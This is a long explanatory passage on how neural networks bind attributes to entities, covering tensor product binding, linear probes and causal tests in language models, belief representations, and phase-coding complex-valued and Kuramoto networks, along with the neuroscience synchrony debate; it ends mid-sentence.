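# How neural networks bind attributes to entities, and what this means for reading model beliefs

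## What the binding problem is and how it can mislead a probe

Binding is the representation of which attributes belong to which entities, and the binding problem is the question of how a neural network, in a brain or a computer, does this. An entity is a thing or a person, such as a square or Alice. An attribute is a property, state, belief or intention of an entity, such as the square's colour or Alice's plan. Neuroscientists and psychologists first studied the problem in perception. It now also matters in interpretability, where researchers try to work out what an artificial network represents by examining the numbers inside it.

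A picture of a red square and a blue circle contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue square and a red circle. A list of those colours and shapes describes both pictures equally well, so it isn't enough to determine the colour of the square.

### Two scenes, one vector

Suppose a network codes colour with one pair of numbers, (1,0) for red and (0,1) for blue, and shape with another pair, (1,0) for square and (0,1) for circle. It represents an object by writing the two pairs side by side, so that a red square is (1,0 | 1,0) and a blue circle is (0,1 | 0,1). With a single object in view this works perfectly. When there are two objects, the network adds their codes:

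- red square and blue circle: (1,0 | 1,0) + (0,1 | 0,1) = (1,1 | 1,1)
- blue square and red circle: (0,1 | 1,0) + (1,0 | 0,1) = (1,1 | 1,1)

The same vector now represents both scenes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some piece of information from a network's internal numbers. Any probe is a function of the vector, so it must give the same output for both scenes. A more powerful probe or more training examples would not help, because the vector no longer contains the information needed to tell the scenes apart.

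A researcher may easily fail to notice that her probe ignores binding. Suppose a network has one number for red and another for square, each 1 if that feature is anywhere in the picture and 0 if not. She trains a linear probe for "red square" on pictures with one object each. The probe could add the two numbers, subtract 1.5, and count a positive result as a yes. A red square gives 0.5, a red circle or a blue square gives −0.5, and a blue circle gives −1.5, so the probe scores 100 percent. But a picture of a blue square and a red circle also gives 0.5, which is a false positive. The probe only detects whether red and a square are both present, and this is equivalent to detecting a red square only when the picture has a single object.

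Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early artificial neural network called the perceptron, described a failure of this kind in 1961. Von der Malsburg retells his example in *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*. One neuron responds to a triangle anywhere, another to a square anywhere, a third to any object in the upper half of the visual field, and a fourth to any object in the lower half. An output neuron for "square in the upper half" can only check that the square neuron and the upper-half neuron are both active, so a triangle above a square also activates it. When the codes of several objects are added together, the objects fuse into one indistinct whole and their binding is lost. Von der Malsburg calls this the superposition catastrophe. Interpretability researchers use "superposition" to mean something else, the storage of more features than a vector has dimensions. The two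 are independent. The network in the example above has a separate dimension for every colour and every shape, but it still loses the binding.

Von der Malsburg argues that a network cannot solve the binding problem by giving each combination its own neuron, such as one for red squares and another for red circles, because the number of combinations grows faster than any supply of neurons. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes already make a thousand combinations. A network also cannot grow a new neuron the moment a new combination appears.

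### Evidence from human vision, and a division of the problem

People sometimes make the mistake that the additive code would predict. Treisman and Gelade's *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (1980) proposed that viewers must attend to each object in turn when they need a conjunction of separable features, such as colour and shape, to tell the objects apart. If so, viewers who have to divide their attention among several objects should sometimes see the colour of one object on the shape of another, an error called an illusory conjunction.

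*Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes a 1982 experiment in which Treisman and Schmidt tested this. Participants briefly saw four coloured shapes between two black digits. After the display disappeared, a cue marked where one of the shapes had been. Participants had to report the digits first and then the features of that shape. To allow for guessing, the experimenters compared how often participants mistakenly reported a feature of another shape on the screen with how often they reported a feature that was nowhere on the screen. The first mistake was more frequent, but the difference disappeared when participants no longer had to report the digits.

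The cause of the errors is still disputed. Henderson and McClelland argue that most illusory conjunctions in the literature occur between closely spaced items and come from crowding, the interference of neighbouring shapes in peripheral vision. Some of these appear even when the display lasts 15 seconds. For widely spaced items, they found in their own experiments that errors depended on the target letter's position relative to the nearest digit and hardly at all on the position of the letter whose colour intruded. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which features mix because they fall inside the same spotlight of attention. *Demystifying visual awareness* argues that the double task is simply too complex, and points out that the experimenters had adjusted the display time to make the task hard enough. So people do miscombine features in their reports, but it is much less certain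 that attention normally binds them.

Von der Malsburg (1981), in *The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, argued that conventional models of the brain had no way to express a relation between two active cells, such as that they represent parts of the same object. He proposed that the timing of their signals could express it, so that cells active in step count as a group. This scheme doesn't need a separate neuron for each combination. He later acknowledged that it limits speed, because the groups must take turns and only a few turns fit into a fraction of a second.

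*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) brought this literature into machine learning and divided the problem into three parts. Segregation means dividing raw input into entities, for example deciding which pixels make up the square. Representation means keeping the information about each entity separate, but in a common format so that the network can compare entities. Composition means using those representations to draw inferences about new arrangements. The coloured shapes example is a failure of representation, because the network could have separated the two objects perfectly in the image and still lost track of which colour went with which shape when it added their codes.

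Greff and colleagues surveyed several remedies for the representation problem. A network can hold a separate vector for each object, but then it needs a way to assign objects to vectors. It can instead keep one shared set of features and attach a grouping signal to each, such as a firing time or the angle of a complex number, but then two red objects conflict because both need the same "red" feature. In 2020 Greff and colleagues argued that neural networks generalised less well than people because the networks could not bind flexibly. That description is now out of date for language models. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) credits Feng and Steinhardt with showing in 2024 that these models carry "binding IDs" from which a researcher can recover who fills which role.

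### Multiplying before adding

A third remedy in the survey is older and has the clearest mathematics. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, still represented several facts together by adding vectors, but he multiplied first. In his vocabulary a role is a place in a structure and a filler is whatever occupies it. For the coloured shapes, let the shape be the role and the colour the filler. To bind a filler f to a role r, the network computes every product of a number in f with a number in r. The result is the tensor product f ⊗ r, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is fᵢrⱼ. With the same codes as before:

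- red square: (1,0) ⊗ (1,0) = [[1,0],[0,0]]
- blue circle: (0,1) ⊗ (0,1) = [[0,0],[0,1]]
- blue square: (0,1) ⊗ (1,0) = [[0,0],[1,0]]
- red circle: (1,0) ⊗ (0,1) = [[0,1],[0,0]]

The first scene is now [[1,0],[0,1]] and the second is [[0,1],[1,0]]. A linear probe for "red square" needs only the top left entry, which is 1 in the first scene and 0 in the second. Multiplying the matrix by the code for square, (1,0), gives the square's colour. The result is the matrix's first column, which is (1,0), or red, in the first scene and (0,1), or blue, in the second. This operation is called unbinding.

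The codes for square and circle can overlap. Let circle be (0.6, 0.8). The first scene becomes [[1,0],[0.6,0.8]], and multiplying by (1,0) now yields (1, 0.6), which is red with some blue mixed in from the circle. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead yields exactly (1,0), or pure red, because (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with the code for square and 0 with the code for circle. Such unbinding vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

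Linear independence also explains why plain addition fails. Smolensky notes that a + b and c + d will differ if the four vectors are linearly independent. The four matrices above meet this condition, but the vectors in the additive code do not, because red square plus blue circle equals blue square plus red circle.

Multiplication preserves the pairing only if the role singles out one entity. If the roles are "colour" and "shape", a red square is red ⊗ colour + square ⊗ shape, and adding a blue circle in the same format gives the same total as a blue square and a red circle. Smolensky has an equivalent case with the two-letter strings ax, bx, ay and by. When the roles are first and second position, no choice of vectors makes the four strings linearly independent, because ax and by together contain the same bindings as bx and ay. Using a specific shape as the role, as in red ⊗ square, works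 as long as only one object has that shape. With two squares, the network needs some other label, such as "first object" or "the one on the left".

Binding vectors this way takes more dimensions than writing them side by side. A filler of n numbers and a role of m numbers take n × m numbers to bind, but only n + m to write side by side. The difference doesn't show in the toy example, since 2 × 2 and 2 + 2 are both 4. With two vectors of 100 numbers each, binding takes 10,000 numbers and writing them side by side takes 200. Binding in a third vector of the same size raises the 10,000 to a million.

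### What a probe reads in a transformer

To find codes like these in a working model, a researcher must first choose which activations to examine. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one place for one input. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads this vector and adds to it. Attention, one component of a layer, carries information from earlier token positions to later ones. A linear probe takes one of these vectors, h, and computes scores Wh + b for the possible answers. The researcher fits W and b to labelled examples.

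Choosing which position to probe can settle part of the binding in advance. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, gave the transformers BART and T5 texts in which someone drains, pours and mixes coloured liquids in a row of beakers. To find out what was in the first beaker at the end, they probed the activations at the words that had first described that beaker. The probe got the complete contents right for about 75 percent of beakers, against 62.7 percent for a baseline that assumed no change. It got every beaker in a scene right much less often, 7.6 percent of the time for BART and 14.3 percent for T5. These results show that the activations carry information about individual entities, but the researchers had supplied the entity by choosing which words to probe. The full stop at the end of a sentence doesn't pick out one entity in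 this way, so if its vector describes several, a probe can recover which attributes belong to which entity only if the vector encodes the pairing.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) tests whether single vectors of this sort have the form of a tensor product. Much interpretability work treats an activation as a sum of concept vectors. The paper points out that such a sum is a "bag-of-numbers", because the codes for 2, 1 and 7 add up to the same total as those for 2, 7 and 1. Yet it is easy to train a network to reverse sequences, which requires keeping track of order. Zhang and McCoy trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time, to copy or reverse six tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 20. They then froze each network and fitted a formula to its final state. The formula binds a vector for each token to a vector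 for its position, adds the results, and applies one linear map to the sum. When they replaced the real state with the formula's output, the rest of the network still produced the right answer 99.97 percent of the time on average.

The fitted formula makes it possible to construct linear probes without training them. The token in second position can be found by undoing the linear map as well as possible, multiplying by the unbinding vector for "second", and comparing the result with each token's vector. These steps are all linear, so together they form a single linear probe. On the simplest recurrent networks, the constructed probes scored between 93 and 100 percent, while trained probes scored at least 99.8. Both kinds did worse on LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design. For the fifth token of the copying task, the constructed probe scored 72 percent and the trained probe 85.

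The method also worked on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations as possible subjects and objects. A probe for these roles must distinguish the actor who sees from the actor who is seen. The constructed probe for the subject was right every time on vectors from EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns sentences into vectors. On vectors from ModernBERT, it was right 90 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a trained probe.

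A probe that successfully reads a pairing may thus be doing the same thing as unbinding. The networks also use fewer dimensions than a full tensor product. In the sequence experiments, the tensor product had 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, while most of the network states had only 256. Zhang and McCoy say they have no principled explanation of why inverting the map works, but suggest that the tensors may occupy only part of the available space. Twenty tokens in six positions make only 120 pairs, which would fit in 256 dimensions.

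The good fit is weaker evidence for tensor products than it first appears, because a network that had memorised every pair separately would fit the formula too. With 64 numbers per token vector and only 20 tokens, the linear map can give each of the 120 pairs a vector unrelated to the others. In an exploratory test, the formula also held for pairs that Zhang and McCoy had left out of the fitting, which favours a shared structure. However, they chose the roles by hand, for sentences that all followed one template.

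### Available and used

Information is available in an activation if a probe can decode it, and used if changing it changes the model's behaviour. Information can be available without being used, and even availability takes some care to establish, because a probe for a property of words may just memorise which words have it. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, researchers therefore run control tasks, in which they assign random labels to words and see how well the probe learns them. If a probe does as well on random labels as on real ones, we can learn little about the model from its success.

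Researchers have to intervene on a model to test whether it uses the information a probe reads. They can remove the direction that the probe reads and check whether the model performs worse, or they can use activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different input. Zhang and McCoy gave the language model OLMo-2-13B the sentence "the actor will see the student" followed by "the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "actor". They then replaced the vector at one position and layer with the corresponding vector from a run in which "linguist" was the subject. If this moves the answer towards "linguist", the vector carries information that the model uses. Patching had this effect at the subject of the sentence in early layers and at the last token in late layers. Adding only the difference that their formula predicted between "actor as subject"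 and "linguist as subject" had almost exactly the same effect as patching.

This kind of patch changes both who is mentioned and who does the seeing. A test of binding alone would keep the same people and swap their places.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives a clear example of information that a probe can decode but the model appears not to use. The paper trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, as in ([{}]). To do this, a model must match each closing bracket to its opening bracket, so the task, like binding, depends on working out what belongs with what. A probe could decode the depth of nesting, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions it read did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the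 one attention link from the closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by about one. Patching located the matching step in the second layer's attention, since clean activations restored no performance when inserted before that attention and full performance when inserted after it.

Even here, it would be too strong to call the directions for depth and distance "unused". When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the vectors that determine where attention goes, they found that these directions help form the link. Whether a direction counts as used therefore depends partly on where one intervenes. These were also tiny models, trained on a task that a single link can solve.

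Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe more relevant to AI safety. It reads whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model is under instructions to answer incorrectly. They broke the activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network in which only a few of the many features are active at once. They then ranked the features by how closely they align with the probe, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. The top hundred features on each list had 12 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. Almost all the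 flips went from "True" to "False", so the intervention gave control over the answer without making the model more honest. The probe's direction as a whole does affect behaviour, but its weights were a poor guide to which features within it did so.

Conversely, a probe can fail to find information that a model uses. In a vision transformer that counts objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that changing middle-layer activations at the objects' positions affected the answer, although probes could barely decode the count from them. In the final layers, probes decoded the count well from the same positions, but changing the activations there no longer affected the answer.

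### What, about which entity, and whose

Suppose a story says that Alice thinks the square is red and Bob thinks it is blue. To read a belief from a model's activations, we need to know its content (red), which entity it is about (the square) and who holds it (Alice). A probe for "red" can detect the content without identifying the entity or the holder. It may respond the same way if Bob thinks the square is red, or if Alice thinks a circle is red. Similarly, a probe for intentions may detect "deceive" without showing who intends to deceive whom.

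Representing who holds a belief requires a second layer of binding, because Alice must be bound to a pairing of a colour with a shape. If a model kept the pairs "red square" and "blue square" and just added codes for Alice and Bob, a reader could recover both opinions but not tell who was mistaken. Smolensky's method handles this case by multiplying again, as in Alice ⊗ red ⊗ square + Bob ⊗ blue ⊗ square, which requires more dimensions.

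Li and colleagues dealt with the first two questions by probing for whole propositions that name their entities, such as "the chest contains the key". Their probe labels each proposition true, false or undetermined given the text so far. They also report that altering the representations changed what the models wrote in predictable ways, so the models used this information. But the labels describe only the situation in the story, so they can't represent a character's false belief about it.

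One possible holder of a belief is the model itself, and researchers who speak of a model's "belief" usually mean something modest. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioural definition close to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's. Under this definition, a model believes something if it consistently gives that answer, or equivalent ones, when asked directly. This doesn't require consciousness. Researchers who work with activations need a definition of an internal state, and *Are language models rational?* (2024) usefully distinguishes storing information from knowing or believing it. People can learn a fact from a model because the information is stored in it, as they can from a library, even if the state that stores it is not a state of knowledge or belief.

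*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for judging whether a representation counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence means consistency across logically related propositions, so a representation should not mark both a statement and its negation as true. Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, including ones the probe wasn't trained on. A representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree, and neither accuracy nor coherence is enough alone. None of the four directly settles who holds the belief. A probe could decode "the square is red" accurately and coherently, on many subjects, from a model that is using the information to predict what Alice will do next. The behavioural definition has the same problem, because a model that has been playing Alice will also consistently answer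 that the square is red.

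## Complex-valued networks: marking objects by phase

Complex numbers are a simple way to build von der Malsburg's idea of grouping by timing into an artificial network. A complex number has a magnitude, which is its distance from zero, and a phase, which is its angle. In a phase code, the magnitude of an activation represents how strongly a feature is present, and features with the same phase belong to the same object. Only differences in phase matter, just as a group of neurons can fire at any time as long as its members fire together.

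Take the coloured shapes again, with one complex number each for red, blue, square and circle. If the square has phase 0° and the circle has phase 180°, every feature of the square is 1 and every feature of the circle is −1:

- red square and blue circle: (1, −1 | 1, −1)
- blue square and red circle: (−1, 1 | 1, −1)

The two scenes now have different vectors. The code still has only four features, though each takes two ordinary numbers to store.

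### The Complex AutoEncoder

Early networks of this kind learned their phases from labelled examples, or acquired them only after training. Löwe, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*, trained a network to develop a phase code without labels showing where the objects were. Their Complex AutoEncoder compresses a small grayscale image and then reconstructs it. Each input pixel becomes a complex number whose magnitude is the pixel's brightness and whose phase is zero.

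Each layer has real weights w, which it applies separately to the real and imaginary parts of its input z:

ψ = w·Re(z) + i(w·Im(z))

The layer then adds one learned bias to the magnitude of ψ and another to its phase. Without the phase bias, every phase would stay at 0° or 180°, because all phases start at zero and the weights are real.

Next comes a gate, which weakens inputs that are out of phase with the rest. The layer applies the same weights to the magnitudes of its inputs and averages the two results. Leaving out the biases, the new magnitude is:

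m = ½|w·z| + ½(w·|z|)

For example, a unit might receive two inputs of magnitude 1, each with weight 1. If the inputs are in phase, the complex sum and the sum of magnitudes are both 2, so the gated output is 2. If they are in opposite phase, the complex sum is 0 but the sum of magnitudes is still 2, so the gated output is 1. A single input would also give 1, so the second input adds nothing. Without the gate, the two inputs would cancel. With two inputs at 0° and a third at 180°, the gated output is ½(1) + ½(3) = 2, as if the third input were absent.

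The layer normalises m, sets negative values to zero and attaches the phase of ψ to the result. The network rescales the magnitudes of its final output to produce the reconstructed image, and training minimises the squared difference from the original. The phases don't appear in this loss, but they help indirectly because the same units can process two objects with less interference if the objects have different phases. Pixels of one object help to predict each other, so letting them cancel also makes the reconstruction worse.

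The researchers recover the objects by placing the output phases on a circle and running k-means, which sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. They choose one cluster per object and one for the background.

### How well it separates objects

The usual score for such groupings is the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index R is the share of pixel pairs on which the predicted and true groupings agree, either because both put the two pixels together or because both put them apart. The adjustment subtracts the agreement E that one would expect by chance from groups of the same sizes:

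adjusted Rand index = (R − E) / (1 − E)

A perfect match scores 1 and chance-level agreement scores 0. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 form one object and pixels 3 and 4 another, but a model groups 1, 2 and 3 together and leaves 4 alone. The groupings agree on three of the six pairs, so R is 0.5. Chance agreement for these group sizes is also 0.5, so the adjusted score is 0. The scores below exclude background pixels, as is usual in this field.

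The Complex AutoEncoder scored 1.000 on images with two simple shapes and on images with three. On images that combined a handwritten digit with a shape, it scored 0.971, while slot attention, a method that gives each object a separate vector, scored 0.089. When Löwe and colleagues trained the Complex AutoEncoder without the gate, its two-shape score fell to 0.074. Without the phase bias, the score fell to 0.100.

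The score dropped to 0.669 with four shapes in an image. The difficulty was the number of objects present at once rather than the variety of shapes, since the network scored 0.969 when each image contained two out of five possible kinds. Löwe, Locatello and Welling (2024), in *Binding Dynamics in Rotating Features*, found that a network with this gate puts two objects about 180° apart and three about 120° apart. In the example with two inputs, the second adds nothing at 180°, 0.5 at 120° and 0.71 at 90°. Four objects spread evenly around a circle would be only 90° from their neighbours, so the gate would do much less to separate them.

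A high score also shows only that the pixels of the square share a phase in the output. The network could achieve this without binding "red" to "square" at an earlier layer. Löwe and colleagues therefore clustered the compressed features in the middle of the 2022 network by phase, and fine-tuned the decoder, the half that reconstructs the image, to draw one object from each cluster. The drawings were accurate, so information about each object was available in those features.

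### Colour images and more objects

The original network worked only on grayscale images. Stanić, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Training of Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*, tested it on three standard sets of colour images: Tetrominoes (Tetris-like blocks), dSprites (two to five flat shapes) and CLEVR (three to six rendered solids). It scored close to zero on all three. They raised the scores considerably by changing the decoder, for example by removing its final squashing function, and called the new version CAE++.

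They then added a second training objective and called the resulting model CtCAE. The objective takes one patch of the image as an anchor, finds other patches with similar and dissimilar magnitudes, and pushes the anchor's phase towards that of the similar patch and away from those of the dissimilar ones. This doubled the score on CLEVR, from 0.27 to 0.54, and the model could separate some scenes with six objects. But magnitudes encode what a patch looks like, so the objective tends to group things that look alike, and the model sometimes merged two yellow objects.

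*Rotating Features for Object Discovery* (Löwe, Lippe et al., 2023) instead enlarges the space of labels by replacing each complex number with a vector of n numbers, whose length represents the feature and whose direction represents the object. More directions can be far apart in a higher-dimensional space than on a circle. With n = 6, the network separated the four shapes perfectly, and it later scored 0.959 on images with ten objects. Those images were deliberately easy, because every object had its own colour and the input included depth. When objects could share colours and the input had no depth, the network tended to group different shapes of the same colour together.

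For photographs, Löwe and colleagues gave the network features from DINO, a pretrained vision model. They scored each real object by its overlap with the best-matching predicted region. Rotating Features averaged 0.407 on the Pascal VOC photographs, compared with 0.440 for the best method based on slot attention. Clustering the DINO features alone gave 0.363, so much of the separation was present before the phase code. Stanić and colleagues also object that the groups in photographs largely correspond to categories rather than individual objects, with several cows in one group, for example.

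The 2024 analysis examined why the gate works, since the mathematical proof covered only inputs in exactly opposite directions. It replaced the gate with a direct calculation that multiplies each input's weight by (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between that input and the unit's provisional output. Aligned inputs therefore keep their full weight and opposite ones lose it entirely. This version scored 0.397 on Pascal VOC, almost the same as the gate, while a network with neither mechanism scored 0.223, no better than cutting the picture into rectangles. The new version placed objects much closer together in angle but still separated them, so the wide spacing comes from the original gate and phase coding does not require it.

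In *Recurrent Complex-Weighted Autoencoders for Unsupervised Object Discovery*, Gopalakrishnan, Stanić and colleagues (2024) introduced SynCx, a model that removes the gate and makes the weights complex too. A complex weight rotates its input before the unit adds it to the others, so a unit can respond to features in a particular phase relation. For example, with weights 1 and −i, two inputs of magnitude 1 produce a sum of 2 if the second is 90° ahead of the first, and 0 if it is 90° behind. A horizontal and a vertical bar that meet may belong to one letter T or to two overlapping squares, and different units can represent these two possibilities.

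A small patch of the image often isn't enough to tell which possibility is right. SynCx therefore starts with random phases and processes the image three times, feeding the output phases back in each time, so that evidence from one patch can reach its neighbours. On dSprites, a version trained with one pass scored 0.57, and a version trained with three scored 0.82. The network also has to compress the image. Without that restriction, it reconstructed Tetrominoes more accurately but scored only 0.10 at grouping the blocks, because it no longer needed phases to summarise which features go together.

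Gopalakrishnan and colleagues compare the adjusted Rand scores of the whole series:

| Model | Tetrominoes | dSprites | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex AutoEncoder | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| CAE++ | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| CtCAE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Rotating Features | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| SynCx | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Slot attention | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

SynCx relies less on colour than Rotating Features does. On a grayscale version of CLEVR, SynCx scored 0.45 and Rotating Features scored 0.22. But neither comes close to slot attention on the colour version, even though CLEVR contains only simple solids on a plain background.

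### Work since 2025

Complex-valued networks remain common in signal processing, where the data are often complex-valued, but few use phase to group objects. More recent work on grouping includes *GASPnet* (2025) and *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics* (2025). The second combines complex activations with coupled oscillators, which shift each other into or out of phase.

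Willems, Sun and Schuller (2026) tested directly whether a network uses its phases. In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks*, they gave phases to whole modules of a network called SyncNet. A module receives another's message at full strength if their phases match, not at all if they are at right angles, and with its sign reversed if they are opposite. The network answered questions about whether one object stood in a given spatial relation to another. In the hardest version, training paired each left-hand object with only one right-hand object, and the test used new pairs. SyncNet got 72.9 percent right, where guessing would give 50, and beat the next best model by 5.1 points.

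When Willems and colleagues froze the phases of the trained network, its accuracy fell to chance, which shows that the network used them. They then trained a version from scratch in which modules were paired by content instead. It reached 70.2 percent accuracy, which differed from the original network's accuracy by an amount within the noise of five training runs. A network that has learned to coordinate by phase may therefore depend on it completely, even though the task doesn't require it.

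### The dispute over synchrony in the brain

These networks are inspired by a still-disputed hypothesis about the brain. According to *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* (2022), Wolf Singer and his co-workers developed von der Malsburg's idea into "binding by synchrony", the claim that neurons signal that their features are related by firing within milliseconds of each other. They proposed that this synchrony arises when rhythms in distant groups of neurons lock together. The best-known evidence came from anaesthetised cats in 1989. Firing at two sites in the visual cortex, about 7 millimetres apart, was most synchronised when one long bar crossed both sites' areas of the visual field. It was less synchronised when two separate bars moved together, and least when they moved in opposite directions.

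Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, pointed out that the original report showed this pattern in only two cases. Their more basic objection was that synchrony could at most signal the result of binding, and doesn't explain how the brain works out which features belong together. In a heap of overlapping arrows, for example, two edges of the same colour may line up and still belong to different arrows.

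They also asked what would read the signal. A neuron that fires only when certain inputs arrive together is a detector for that combination, and the hypothesis was supposed to make such detectors unnecessary. The signal would also be hard to detect. A cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it emits, so many spikes coincide by chance within any window of 5 to 10 milliseconds. One cycle of a 40 Hz rhythm lasts 25 milliseconds, so it has room for only a handful of distinguishable groups.

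*Differences in gamma frequencies across visual cortex restrict their possible use* (Ray and Maunsell, 2010) raised another problem for the hypothesis, which relied on a fast oscillation called the gamma rhythm. In awake macaques, the rhythm's frequency rose with the contrast of the stimulus. When contrast varied across a large stimulus, sites only 400 micrometres apart oscillated at different frequencies, so they could not keep a constant phase relation. Two sites at 40 and 45 Hz, for example, would go from in phase to opposite phase in a tenth of a second.

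*Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex* (2021) replies that synchrony doesn't need a sustained rhythm. In awake animals it comes in short, irregular bouts, and any oscillation tends to last only a few cycles, so phases have less time to drift apart. *Principles of gamma synchrony predict figure–ground perception in texture stimuli* (2026) argues that the frequency differences are useful, because they let neighbouring groups of neurons synchronise only if their frequencies are similar. It reports experiments and simulations in support. This would explain how some grouping is computed, which Shadlen and Movshon had said was left unexplained. The account fits a patch of uniform texture better than the overlapping arrows, where similar neighbours may belong to different objects.

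Direct evidence for a general mechanism remains weak. *Does neuronal synchrony underlie visual feature grouping* (2005) found that the synchrony of spikes in a motion-sensitive visual area depended little on whether features were grouped. Gamma synchrony in the local electric field increased with grouping, but the change was small compared with the variation between recording sites.

The artificial networks avoid some of these objections. They learn the grouping through training, and the gate or the complex weights respond to the phases at every layer, so the networks don't need a separate mechanism to detect them.

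### Reading a phase code from outside

A researcher who examines the activations has no such gate. If she trains a probe on magnitudes alone, it receives (1, 1 | 1, 1) for both scenes of coloured shapes, the same vector that the additive code produced, so it can't recover which colour goes with which shape. Across the whole Complex AutoEncoder, rotating all the input phases by the same angle also rotates the output phases by that angle but leaves the output magnitudes unchanged.

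Giving a linear probe the real and imaginary parts may not be enough either. Suppose the network sometimes gives the square phase 0° and the circle 180°, and sometimes the reverse. A red square and blue circle then produce either (1, −1 | 1, −1) or (−1, 1 | −1, 1). These vectors are negatives of each other, so a linear probe with bias b gives them scores of s + b and −s + b. To detect this pairing, the probe must give both vectors positive scores, which requires a positive b. It must also give both vectors for a blue square and red circle negative scores, which requires a negative b, so no linear probe can tell the two pairings apart.

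Multiplying the number for red by the number for square distinguishes the two scenes, since the product is 1 in both versions of the first and −1 in both versions of the second. For phases in general, one multiplies one activation by the complex conjugate of the other, which is the same number with the sign of its angle reversed. The real part of the product is the two magnitudes times the cosine of the phase difference. Smolensky's tensor product multiplies when it stores a binding, so a linear probe can then read it, whereas a phase code leaves the multiplication to be done at readout.

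Weak activations have nearly random phases, but discarding them can introduce a bias. A red object produces almost nothing in the blue channel and a blue object almost nothing in the red, so setting weak values to zero may separate the two by colour even if their phases are identical. Reviewers raised this concern about CtCAE. Stanić and colleagues replied that fewer than 1 percent of pixels in dSprites and CLEVR fell below their threshold, and that lowering it to zero hardly changed the scores. In Rotating Features, Löwe and colleagues addressed the bias by averaging directions across the colour channels, including only those with strong activations.

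The choice of layer also matters. Rotating Features separated ten objects in its output but yielded at most two at a time from its compressed middle layer. SynCx had to use the phases in its second-to-last layer because those in its output separated the objects less clearly.

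## Kuramoto networks: oscillators that synchronise within an object

In a complex-valued network, phases shift as a side effect of adding complex numbers. A Kuramoto network has an explicit rule for how phases pull on each other. The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto proposed the rule in the 1970s to explain how large groups of chemical and biological oscillators fall into step. Each oscillator i has a phase θᵢ and a natural frequency ωᵢ, the speed at which its phase would advance if it were alone. The other oscillators speed it up or slow it down:

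θ̇ᵢ = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

The dot stands for the rate of change. A positive coupling Jᵢⱼ moves oscillator i towards the phase of oscillator j, and a negative one moves it away.

Suppose there are only two oscillators and each has a coupling of K/2 to the other. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the rate of change of their phase difference φ = θ₁ − θ₂:

φ̇ = (ω₁ − ω₂) − K sin φ

The oscillators lock when φ stops changing, which requires sin φ = (ω₁ − ω₂)/K. A sine can't exceed 1 in size, so they can lock only if K is at least |ω₁ − ω₂|. Two rhythms at 40 and 45 Hz, for example, differ by 5 cycles, or about 31 radians, per second. If K is 62, they settle with the faster one about 30° ahead. If K is 20, the faster one repeatedly laps the other.

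With many oscillators, the couplings determine which groups form. An example network has one oscillator each for red, blue, square and circle, all with the same natural frequency. If red and square attract each other, blue and circle attract each other, and all other pairs repel, the four settle into two groups 180° apart. But for a blue square and a red circle, blue would have to attract square and red would have to attract circle. The same fixed couplings therefore can't bind both scenes correctly, so the network must either have separate oscillators for each place in the image or compute the couplings afresh for each image. Shadlen and Movshon objected that synchrony in the brain could only signal the result of binding; in a Kuramoto network, the couplings determine that result.

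KomplexNet, the network in *Enhancing deep neural networks through complex-valued representations and Kuramoto synchronization dynamics*, uses separate oscillators for each position in the image. Its first layer has learned couplings between neighbouring positions and a weak repulsion between all positions, so phases at nearby positions converge and those at distant positions separate. In images of two handwritten digits, the digits end up with nearly opposite phases. The phase labels the individual digit rather than its class, since a 9 can get different phases in different images. KomplexNet classified overlapping digits better than an otherwise similar complex-valued network without the Kuramoto step. However, its couplings come from a training objective that rewards equal phases within each group and opposite phases between groups, so the network didn't have to discover this way of separating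 objects.

### AKOrN: unit vectors in place of angles

Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, made the couplings learnable from an ordinary task. In their network, AKOrN, each oscillator is a vector xᵢ of N numbers with length 1, so it is a point on a circle if N is 2 and on a sphere if N is 3. They usually set N to 4. The vectors move according to

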